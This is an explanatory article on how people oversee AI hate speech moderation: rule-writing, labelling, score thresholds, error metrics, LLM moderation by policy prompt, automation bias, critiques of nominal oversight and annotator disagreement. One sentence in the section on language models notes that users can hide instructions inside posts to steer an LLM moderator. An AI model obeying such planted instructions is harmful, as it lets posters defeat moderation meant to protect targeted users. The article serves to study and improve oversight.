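# Human oversight of AI hate speech detection and moderation

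## How does hate speech moderation work, and where do people take part?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform and deciding whether to leave it up, remove it, show it to fewer people or add a warning. Hate speech is one of the harder things to moderate because the same words can be an attack in one post and a complaint about an attack in another. Large platforms also receive far more posts than any workforce could read, so software does most of the searching and much of the removing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*.

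People still write the rules, label the examples the software learns from, set the score at which the system acts, review doubtful posts, hear appeals and check the results. Some of these jobs never involve looking at an individual post, but they can matter more than those that do.

### Hateful, offensive and illegal speech

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy defines hateful conduct as "direct attacks against people – rather than concepts or institutions" based on a protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. The policy therefore prohibits "Catholics are rats" but generally allows "Catholicism is a fraud".

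Criminal law tends to be narrower than platform rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" when it is intentional and directed against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. States may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The decision's list leaves out disability, sex and sexual orientation, which are all on Meta's list. Meta also removes posts that call a religious group stupid, which on its own is hard to describe as incitement.

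Offensive speech is profane or aggressive language that attacks no protected group, such as abuse directed at a referee. *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), published by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommends that states distinguish between speech that deserves a criminal penalty, speech that civil or administrative law should handle, and speech that is offensive or harmful but not severe enough to restrict. For the third category, it proposes responses such as counter-speech and education. It recommends that authorities judge severity by considering the content, the political and social context, the speaker's intent and standing, how the message spreads, who hears it and whom it targets. Most of that information is not in the text of a post. People also disagree about where to draw the lines between categories, and the data used to train models reflects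 their disagreement.

### One post, from the rule to retraining

Take an invented post: "'Migrants are cockroaches.' Heard that on the bus this morning. Nobody said a word."

The author may be appalled, or may have enjoyed the remark and be pleased that nobody objected. A prosecutor would have to prove intent and argue that "migrants" stands in for a national or ethnic group. The platform's task is easier because it needs no proof, but harder because it has to deal with the post at once, along with millions of others.

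Policy staff made the earliest decision when they wrote the rules, long before the bus post appeared. Meta's rule forbids comparing people to insects and protects migrants from attacks of that severity. It also lets users repeat someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them, provided the intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. Policy staff could have chosen to leave unclear cases up instead, and their choice may determine what happens to the bus post.

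A public rule is too general to train a model on, so staff write detailed guidelines for annotators, assemble training examples, set thresholds and train the annotators. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calls this operationalisation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling at Meta. Policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then train expert reviewers over a couple of months, and these reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction.

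Annotators might well disagree about how to label the bus post. Someone then has to decide whether to use the majority's label, let a senior colleague choose, or drop the example from the dataset. The model learns from whichever label is kept. If the policy changes later, the old labels tend to stay because, as Palla and colleagues note, reviewing them is often impractical.

A classifier trained on those labels now gives the bus post a score, say 0.71. Engineers influenced that score by choosing the model's input. The input might be the text alone, but the example prompt that Liu and colleagues print also has room for the account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts. A human reader could learn a good deal about what happened on that bus from a bio that reads "refugee caseworker".

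Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model makes the prediction and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers. In its simplest form, the second system acts on a post if its score *s* is at least a threshold τ. Suppose the company automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or higher and sends those that score from 0.60 up to 0.95 to a reviewer (invented figures). The bus post then goes to a reviewer. No reviewer would see it if the removal threshold were 0.70, because it would be removed automatically, or if the review threshold were 0.75, because it would be left up.

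Users never see these numbers. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to tune the threshold τ on labelled examples held back from training until the system meets a target for precision, recall or cost. The tuning is arithmetic, but people set the target by judging how many innocent posts the company is willing to take down to catch one more hateful one.

Once the bus post is in the queue, Meta ranks it against other posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, so an ambiguous post with forty views may wait. Automation also routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Reviewers need this knowledge because the same symbol can mean different things in different countries. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, gives the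 example of the OK-hand emoji, which signals approval in the United States and is an obscene gesture in Brazil. Meta also lets its technology settle some user reports without human review.

If the reviewer removes the post, the author gets a notice. Someone at the company has decided whether it includes only the name of the rule, or also the offending sentence and whether a person or a model made the decision. The Council of Europe recommends that the law require a short and precise explanation and a timely, accessible and fair appeal, with a court as the last resort. If the appeal form's designers left room for an explanation, the author can put their intention on record for the first time, for example by writing "I was condemning it". A second reviewer or a second model then decides the appeal.

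The last step also affects the labels, because Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its technology. If the removal stands, the bus post may become a training example of hate speech, and a later post that recounts an ugly remark in similar words may get a higher score. If the appeal succeeds, someone still has to make sure that the corrected label, rather than the original, reaches the training set.

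### Counting the mistakes

A few standard terms describe the two kinds of error that moderation systems make. For example, a platform might receive 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the hate speech rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Allowed by the rule | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Left up | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Removing the 40 allowed posts is over-enforcement, and leaving up the 20 forbidden posts is under-enforcement. Accuracy is close to useless here, because this system gets 99.4% of posts right and a system that removed nothing would get 99%.

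With a higher threshold, the system removes only 60 posts, 57 of them rightly. Precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 57%. Over-enforcement drops from 40 posts to 3, while under-enforcement rises from 20 to 43. The model and the posts are the same, but the higher threshold shifts harm from people whose posts are wrongly removed to people targeted by the hate speech that stays up.

Prevalence is the share of posts that break the rule, or the share of views that go to such posts. In the example, prevalence by posts starts at 1% and falls to about 0.2% after the removals in the table. Meta's *Prevalence metric* divides the estimated number of views of violating content by the estimated number of all views, so one missed post with a million views counts for more than nineteen that nobody opened. Staff get the estimate by labelling a sample of views, sometimes with two people per item and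 a third to break ties, although AI tools will contribute to the measurement, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Prevalence does not measure over-enforcement, such as the 40 posts removed by mistake, so a platform could lower it simply by removing more of everything.

Calculating any of these figures also requires someone to have decided which posts actually break the rule, and people disagree about whether the bus post does.

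### Trained classifiers and language models with a policy

A trained classifier scored the bus post. Platforms increasingly also use a large language model (LLM), a general text model, to judge posts against the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a model for this purpose, explains the difference. Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and it learns to separate forbidden posts from the rest without ever receiving the policy text. If nearly every quoted insult in those examples happened to be hateful, the classifier may flag posts that quote an insult even if the policy allows them. An LLM receives the policy with each post and returns a verdict with written reasoning.

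Classifiers and LLMs differ most when the rules change. If the policy team decides that quoted attacks should stay up unless the author endorses them, a classifier needs new guidelines, new labels and retraining. Liu and colleagues estimate that gathering a few thousand expert labels takes several months. With an LLM, the team may be able to make the change by editing a sentence in the prompt, the instructions that the model receives. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt.

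Policy-as-prompt is convenient, but it makes moderation decisions depend on the exact wording of the prompt. A large set of labels averages out an annotator's occasional mistake, but nothing similar offsets a flaw in a prompt. Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can significantly change the output. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that a minor rewording of the policy can reverse the decision on an unchanged post. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that users can hide instructions to the model inside their posts, and concludes that policy-as-prompt is not stable enough to use on its own.

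This arrangement still needs human labels, but much of the labelling moves from training to testing. The main way to find out whether a prompt conveys the policy is to compare the model's decisions with those of people who know the policy. Some LLMs are also trained with human labels. OpenAI, for example, rewarded its internal version for matching the judgements of human experts. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its LLM working from the policy alone.

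Thresholds survive as well. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a system at TikTok in which the model answers a question about a video with a single word, yes or no. Inside the model each word has a raw score, ℓ, and the engineers convert the pair into a number between 0 and 1:

score = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no))

Someone then has to pick a cut-off, just as before. This is harder with models that write out their reasoning first, because Liu and colleagues found that their scores bunch up near 0 and 1. The model has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it produces its answer, so a doubtful post like the one from the bus can get a score that looks certain. To correct for this, they run the model several times on the same post and average the results.

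Cost keeps platforms from giving every post to an LLM. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of the field, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) write that platforms typically screen everything with small, fast models and use the LLM for grey areas, such as sarcasm or coded language. At TikTok, the screening model compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones, some of which annotators picked by hand, and only close matches go on to the larger model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this design, since the larger model never examines what the screening model misses. The people who pick videos for the bank therefore help determine which new videos the larger model examines.

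### Where a person can stand

"Human in the loop" is a fairly strict term meaning that a person takes part in the individual decision. The reviewer who opened the bus post was in the loop, but if the post had scored 0.97, the system would have removed it without anyone reviewing it.

A person can also have the power to step in, with the machine's decision standing unless they do. For example, a reviewer may hear an appeal against an automatic removal, or an engineer on duty may notice that removals have tripled since the morning and switch off a faulty rule. They can only act if something alerts them, so a mistaken removal stands if the author does not appeal and the dashboard looks normal.

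Other people design and audit the system. They draft the exception for quoted speech, set the 0.95 threshold, and check a sample of last month's removals to see how many were wrong. They will probably never see the bus post, but their choices affect every post on the platform.

Companies often describe these roles together. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, which accompanies the company's move towards enforcement by more advanced AI, says that people "remain central". They set policy, train and monitor the models, and take the highest-stakes decisions, including the final one on appeals over disabled accounts. Most of these tasks are design and audit, and people can do everything on the list without anyone having read a given post. If a post is removed automatically because it scored 0.97, and its author doesn't appeal, human judgement has affected the decision only through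 earlier choices, such as setting the removal threshold at 0.95.

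## What makes human oversight real rather than nominal?

Under some conditions, people can control moderation through choices they make in advance, even for posts that nobody reads. Having a reviewer read a post does not guarantee human control.

### Control from a distance

One account of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

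Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and would still respond to them if the facts were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. A hate speech classifier that removes any post containing the word "cockroaches", including complaints about an attack, has the same defect. One way to check is to add "I was ashamed to hear it" to the post about the bus and see whether the score falls, then change the bus to a train and see whether the score stays the same.

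Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen on a platform if the engineers know that the classifier handles quotation badly but assume that reviewers will fix its mistakes, while the head of policy accepts responsibility for removals but believes that the classifier handles quotation well.

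On this account, nobody has to approve each removal, so a platform could control the removal of posts that no employee ever reads. But a policy team that has never checked how its classifier handles quoted insults can't claim control over their removal. Control doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a company could deliberately and competently run a system that removes too much.

### What an overseer needs

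Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that the person supervising a system is effective if and only if that person can change what happens (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), can decide and act on the decision (self-control), and wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who lacks one of them.

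For human oversight to be real, reviewers need information, competence, time, independence, a motive to disagree and the power to change the outcome. One account leaves out competence because a competent person is simply more likely to meet the other conditions, but platforms need a more practical list because they have to hire, train and schedule reviewers.

A reviewer lacks power if they restore a post and the same classifier removes it again an hour later. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". A reviewer would also face a pseudo-option if the review screen offered six kinds of violation but no button for "allowed".

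A reviewer lacks information if the screen shows only "Migrants are cockroaches", without the rest of the post or the thread around it. A reviewer who can see the whole thread may still lack competence, because they don't know the dialect or the exception for quoted speech. Even a competent reviewer won't read the thread with only a few seconds per post, and may not read it properly when exhausted late in a shift.

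It is harder to notice whether reviewers are judging independently of the system. If the screen shows "hate speech, 0.93" before reviewers read the post, the score anchors their judgment, and they tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting people judge the post before they see the output. They also point out that a reliable system makes automation bias more likely. After 200 correct verdicts in a row, checking the next one seems like a waste of effort.

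Reviewers lose the motive to disagree with the model if they have to write a justification for overturning it but not for agreeing with it, or if the company's quality score counts every disagreement as a mistake. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns of such harmful incentives. Boredom also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which extends the four conditions with research on job design, stresses that overseers should see their contribution as meaningful. That is difficult when nearly every check leaves the model's decision unchanged.

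### Agreement rates and planted errors

Suppose a model gives verdicts on 100 posts and gets 5 wrong. A reviewer goes through all 100 and overturns 1. That leaves 4 errors if the overturned verdict was wrong and 6 if it was right, but either way the log will record that a human reviewed every post.

The agreement rate, which is the share of verdicts the reviewer leaves alone, doesn't help much:

| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the model | Errors left |
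|---|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 100% | 5 |
| Corrects one error | 99% | 4 |
| Corrects all five errors | 95% | 0 |
| Overturns five correct verdicts | 95% | 10 |

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer's oversight is real. A reviewer who makes no mistakes and one who makes moderation worse can both agree with the model 95% of the time. A 99% agreement rate may mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading the posts. Nobody can tell which from the log, because it doesn't record which decisions were correct.

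The platform can test how often a reviewer catches errors by planting some in the queue. Policy staff pick, say, 50 posts, decide the correct verdicts, attach wrong ones and add the posts to the queue. The posts look like any others to the reviewer, and the decisions on them affect no real user. If the reviewer overturns 10 of the wrong verdicts, the detection rate is 20%. At that rate, the reviewer would correct about 1 of the 5 genuine errors in the example. Because the test is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Staff also need to include posts with correct verdicts, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch all 50 errors.

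The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. A reviewer may catch an obvious slur that the model supposedly missed and still approve the removal of the bus post. Disputed posts pose a deeper problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a machine has biased an overseer requires knowing the unbiased answer, and that people may disagree about that answer where fairness is at stake. If policy staff can't agree about the bus post, they can't plant it as an error. The method therefore works best on errors that informed people would recognise as errors, and reveals little about how well reviewers handle contested cases.

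An article in Tech Policy Press calls for testing whether people can still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it. A test in the first week of the job would miss carelessness that develops later. Planted errors may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter known errors in training get better at spotting errors on the real system.

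### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that requiring human oversight often makes matters worse. People mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad advice and override good advice, and a record of overrides doesn't prove that the overrides were correct. The requirement nonetheless makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can then blame front-line staff for a system the staff didn't choose.

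Green's criticism can hold even when the reviewer corrects 1 error in 5, because the company may have accepted a less accurate model on the grounds that a person checks it. Suppose the company would run a model without a reviewer only if it made at most 2 errors per 100 decisions, but accepts one that makes 5 because a person checks everything. The reviewer corrects 1 of the 5, so users face 4 errors instead of at most 2. Whether companies lower their standards like this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that a human in the loop increases people's uptake of AI and may reduce accuracy.

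Green's remedy is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that Green's evidence counts against badly designed jobs rather than oversight itself. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed, noting that operators have caught machine errors in some settings and that researchers now know more about what helps. They also acknowledge Green's answer that remedies such as training and confidence scores help inconsistently. This inconsistency looks like a good reason to test each arrangement, which is effectively what Green demands.

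### Experiments with biased advice

Experiments outside moderation give Green considerable support, though not all the results agree. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. Some got advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from a generic, discriminatory one, and both groups were equally likely to follow it.

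The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), describing the same study, reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so automation bias may not explain the result. Ignoring advice is different from correcting it, because a recruiter who ignores a biased recommendation may apply their own bias instead. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later added that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so improving the model helped where adding a person had not.

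Telling overseers about an AI's bias may not change how often they follow it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole, with recommendations from an AI designed to be right half the time. In one condition, participants also saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, which was sometimes large and sometimes small. They followed the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, not a statistically significant difference.

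The title refers to a more hopeful result. Daish and colleagues measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average gap was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with it and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions, and this gap tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if bias stays the same. An unbiased participant who got 60% of decisions right, about the average here, would have expected gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points. A simulation the team ran beforehand found no significant effect of the differing numbers of decisions, but the observed gaps are so close to those expected by chance that they are weak evidence of greater fairness.

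The best evidence against a blanket reading of Green comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 real recruiting jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Its measure compares women's chance of selection with men's, so 1 means parity. Where recruiters consulted the AI's list of candidates, its top recommendations scored 0.71. The people the recruiters contacted from that list scored 0.79, and including candidates they then found through their own searches raised the figure to 0.85. Recruiters who did not consult the list scored 0.81.

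People partly corrected the machine, and the two together did better than either alone. But the study wasn't randomised. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job looked, so the comparison with those who skipped it is unreliable. The site also hides names, photos and gender, so it is unlikely that recruiters were simply counting women. The candidates who got the most scrutiny formed the most balanced group, so closer reading may explain the balance.

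These recruiters decided whom to contact, and they could search beyond the AI's list for people it had missed. A moderator may lack such powers. A reviewer who receives one flagged post at a time can't look for hate speech that the model didn't flag.

### Dietrich's case for checking afterwards

Large social networks cannot easily take Green's option of not adopting the algorithm. Dietrich (2024) argues in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks* that they have no alternative to automation, and uses a process of elimination to determine which kind of human oversight could work.

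There are too many removals for a person to check each one, and hurried reviewers would simply approve the AI's verdicts. If only hard cases go to people, the AI has to pick them, and Dietrich sees no reason to expect it to be better at recognising hard cases than at deciding them. It may mistake an ironic post for clear hate speech and delete it without human review. A complaints procedure isn't enough either. It works only if most people don't use it, members of disadvantaged groups may use it least, and a successful complaint doesn't necessarily change the model.

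The remaining option is monitoring after the fact, in which an independent team would regularly examine complaints and a random sample of removed posts, look for typical errors and biases, and make the platform correct the system. Dietrich wants the law to require this, and criticises the EU's AI Act for leaving hate speech moderation off its list of high-risk uses.

He admits that monitoring comes too late for the person whose post was removed, and that it gives nobody a right to human review. He still defends it because he argues that the alternatives, banning the networks or letting every post through, would both be worse for free speech, since unchecked hate speech silences its targets. He adds that wrongful removals are occasional and arbitrary, unlike a censor's ban on a person or an opinion, that the affected users can usually still speak, and that a platform can demote a doubtful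 post instead of deleting it.

Referring hard cases to a person can help even if some are missed, so Dietrich's argument against referral falls short. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the model proposes a set of answers likely to include the right one, and a person decides only if the set contains more than one. On some tasks, joint decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from that set. Dietrich is right that the model's confident mistakes never reach a person this way, but that is a reason to add random samples to referral rather than drop it. The large number of removals also doesn't rule out having people review rare and serious decisions, such as closing an account, before they take effect.

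Another gap in his sample is that it covers only removed posts, although he argues that the hate speech a system misses drives people out of public debate. A sample of posts left up would have to be much larger to turn up as many mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a third of the 120 removals were mistakes, so a sample of 100 removals would contain about 33. Only 20 of the 9,880 posts left up were hateful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two.

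Dietrich's moral argument depends largely on the claim that errors are arbitrary, which may be false. He accepts that the more a system errs against particular groups or opinions, the closer it comes to censorship, but he expects monitoring to find such patterns and retraining to remove them. The monitors could fail at this for the same reasons as any reviewer. If they see the model's verdict before they judge a post, it may anchor them too, and if the company can ignore their findings, they have only a pseudo-option.

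## Who decides what counts as hate speech, and how does a model learn it?

An auditor can call a removal mistaken only by comparing it with a standard for what counts as hate speech. People set that standard before the model goes live by deciding which groups the rule protects, whether the speaker's intent matters, which posts go into the training data, and whose reading of those posts to use when people disagree. The model then applies these decisions, including any that nobody wrote down, millions of times.

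### Definitions, intent and satire

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text. Of these, 23 came with no definition of what was being labelled, and 71 used a definition borrowed from earlier work. Of the definitions given, 60% named the grounds for hate, such as religion or sexual orientation, and 36% referred to intent. Leaving something out of a definition is also a policy decision. If the guidelines omit caste, annotators will probably label a caste insult as offensive rather than hateful, and the classifier will learn to leave caste insults up.

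Whether the bus post counts as hate speech depends on the intent of its author, who may have been reporting an insult or enjoying it. Annotators rarely get much help judging intent. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Wang, Koneru and colleagues surveyed 42 papers that introduced datasets of online abuse. Twenty mentioned intent in their instructions or definitions. Fifteen gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or details of the account, and 14 asked who the target was, but only three did all of this.

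Mentioning intent is also an easy standard to meet. A 2017 dataset of tweets compiled by Davidson and colleagues meets it, even though its annotators saw no context and had to infer intent from the text of each tweet. Detection models had little more information. Of 168 papers about them, 16 used information about the user and two took account of a platform's policy. The search for those papers ended in early 2024, so the counts probably understate what current systems receive.

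How much a poster's intention matters depends on the rule. The 2024 TikTok policy that Wang, Koneru and colleagues quote covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so an attack breaks it whatever the poster meant. In Meta's rule, intention matters mostly as an exception for people who repeat hateful words to condemn them. Annotators working under such rules don't have to work out what every poster intended, but they need to know the exception and see enough of the thread to apply it. Extra context can also cause problems, since annotators may interpret it differently, tire sooner and see more of users' private lives. The survey suggests asking users about their purpose when they post. The person who wrote the bus post could then tick "reporting something I heard", but people who post hate for fun would soon learn to tick it too.

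Satire is harder to judge than quotation because it often has no quotation marks or other signal. Policy staff have to decide whether a joke may repeat a stereotype to mock it, and what annotators should do when the intent is unclear. Palla and colleagues recommend testing the system on a case library of difficult real examples, including satire and local references.

### Which posts go into the dataset

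Hate speech is rare enough that annotators would spend most of their time on harmless posts if they labelled a random sample, so dataset creators search for it instead. According to Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 73 of the 135 datasets used keyword searches, and others drew on pages that attract abuse or users who produce it. A keyword search mostly finds the kind of hate speech that its author already had in mind. Antisemitic conspiracy theories, for example, often contain no slurs, so a search for slurs would miss them. Seven datasets used another model's scores to choose posts, so a model trained on them will probably miss the same kinds of hate speech as the earlier one.

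Searching for hateful posts to build a dataset also inflates a classifier's measured precision, because it raises the share of posts that are hateful. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a dataset where 40% of posts are hateful, its precision is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.006), or 98%. On a platform where 1% are hateful, its precision is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099), or 45%. If the platform sets its removal threshold using the first figure, more than half of the posts it removes will not be hateful.

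### One reading or many

Annotators then need instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Prescriptive annotation asks people to apply one written rule, whether or not they agree with it, so a disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. Descriptive annotation asks for people's own opinions, and disagreement may be what the researcher wants to record. Dataset creators who choose neither approach end up with labels that neither apply a rule consistently nor survey opinion properly.

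One experiment compared asking people for their own opinion with asking them to apply set criteria. Sixty people, split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other using detailed guidelines.

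| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| A request for their opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The opinion group's figures imply a Pₑ of about 0.67, so its 73.9% agreement is only slightly higher than chance would produce. The short definition didn't help. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views instead.

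High agreement shows only that people applied the rule consistently, which they can also do with a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines at least make the rule visible, so outsiders can dispute it. They also concede that guidelines never cover every post, and that whoever chooses the one belief to encode may disregard marginalised people. Descriptive annotation avoids that choice but needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post to represent a population's opinion. A platform has to enforce a rule, so it needs prescriptive labels and still has to decide whose reading becomes the rule.

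### What annotators bring with them

The classic evidence that annotators' views affect their labels comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Participants who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who considered hate speech more harmful tended to rate them as more racist (0.53). Conservative participants were more likely to rate African American English as toxic (a loose term for hateful, abusive or offensive language). A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

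Participants' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants 3.59. Hiring annotators by race is therefore an unreliable way to get a particular set of views. These participants were giving their own opinions, and detailed guidelines might have narrowed the gaps. But it is hard to check what happened in most existing datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* surveyed 135 datasets and found no reported information about who the annotators were for 78 of them. Only three included annotators' political leanings.

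Recent work suggests that outsiders, though assumed to overlook harm, sometimes see more of it than members of the group being discussed. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, balanced between members of each group and outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and in most of these cases outsiders saw harm where members saw none. This was common with posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. All the annotators lived in the United States, and language models wrote the posts and the conversations around them, so the proportions could well differ on a real platform.

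Members of a group don't all agree on what counts as hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that simply comparing insiders with outsiders hides these differences.

Carelessness explains some of the disagreement between people who label hate speech, but probably not most of it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputes were purely about whether a post was hateful or only offensive. The crowdworkers also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58% of the pairs who split over that question, the two people had more than half of their highlighted words in common, so they had noticed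 much the same words but judged them differently.

### Ten annotators and one post

Suppose ten people label the bus post without detailed guidelines. Three are migrants, who call it hateful because the author repeats the insult without objecting to it. The other seven read it as a complaint about a silent bus and say it isn't hateful. Someone has to turn these ten answers into training data for a model.

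The usual method is a majority vote, which 48 of the 135 surveyed datasets use. The bus post is then labeled "not hateful", and the training data looks the same as if all ten annotators had agreed. Voting reduces random mistakes. If there is a right answer and each of three annotators independently finds it 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, of the time. But this reasoning doesn't apply when people disagree because of what they know or value. The three migrants didn't make independent mistakes, and with only three of the ten votes, they lose even when they all agree.

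A second option is to keep the split as a probability of 0.3, known as a soft label. If *p* is the model's predicted probability that the post is hateful, training tries to minimise

loss = −0.3 ln *p* − 0.7 ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *p* = 0.3. With the majority label, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*), which keeps falling as *p* approaches 0, so the model learns to be certain. A soft label preserves the doubt, which a platform could use to send the post to a reviewer. But with the invented thresholds from earlier, where review starts at 0.60, a score of 0.3 leaves the post up, just as the majority label does. The score also doesn't record who disagreed, and three inattentive annotators would produce the same number.

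Muhumuza and colleagues trained models on HateXplain with majority labels and with soft labels. Both matched the majority label on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones, so soft labels didn't improve accuracy. But this measure counts a prediction as wrong if it matches the minority's label, even though the paper questions the majority label. The confidence figures are more informative. When the models misclassified posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels and 0.65 with soft labels. A third model, which learned 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged the predictions, had an average confidence of 0.50 on such errors, though it matched the majority on only 55% of disputed posts.

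In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose letting practitioners choose whose opinions should count. Their model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new post. A practitioner then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and can vary it with the subject of the post. The system draws 100 juries of annotators that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. Because the ratings are predicted, the annotators on these juries have not read the post.

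If migrants hold eight of the 12 jury seats and everyone votes as in the example, 67% of the jury calls the bus post hateful. The table also shows the reverse case, in which the three migrants see no harm but the seven others do.

| Method | Only the three migrants say "hateful" | Only the seven others say "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Soft label | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jury with eight migrants | Hateful (67%) | Not hateful (33%) |

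Given Suvarna and colleagues' findings, the case in the right-hand column may be more common for some groups. If so, weighting a jury towards the target group would leave more posts up, including reclaimed slurs that outsiders mistake for attacks.

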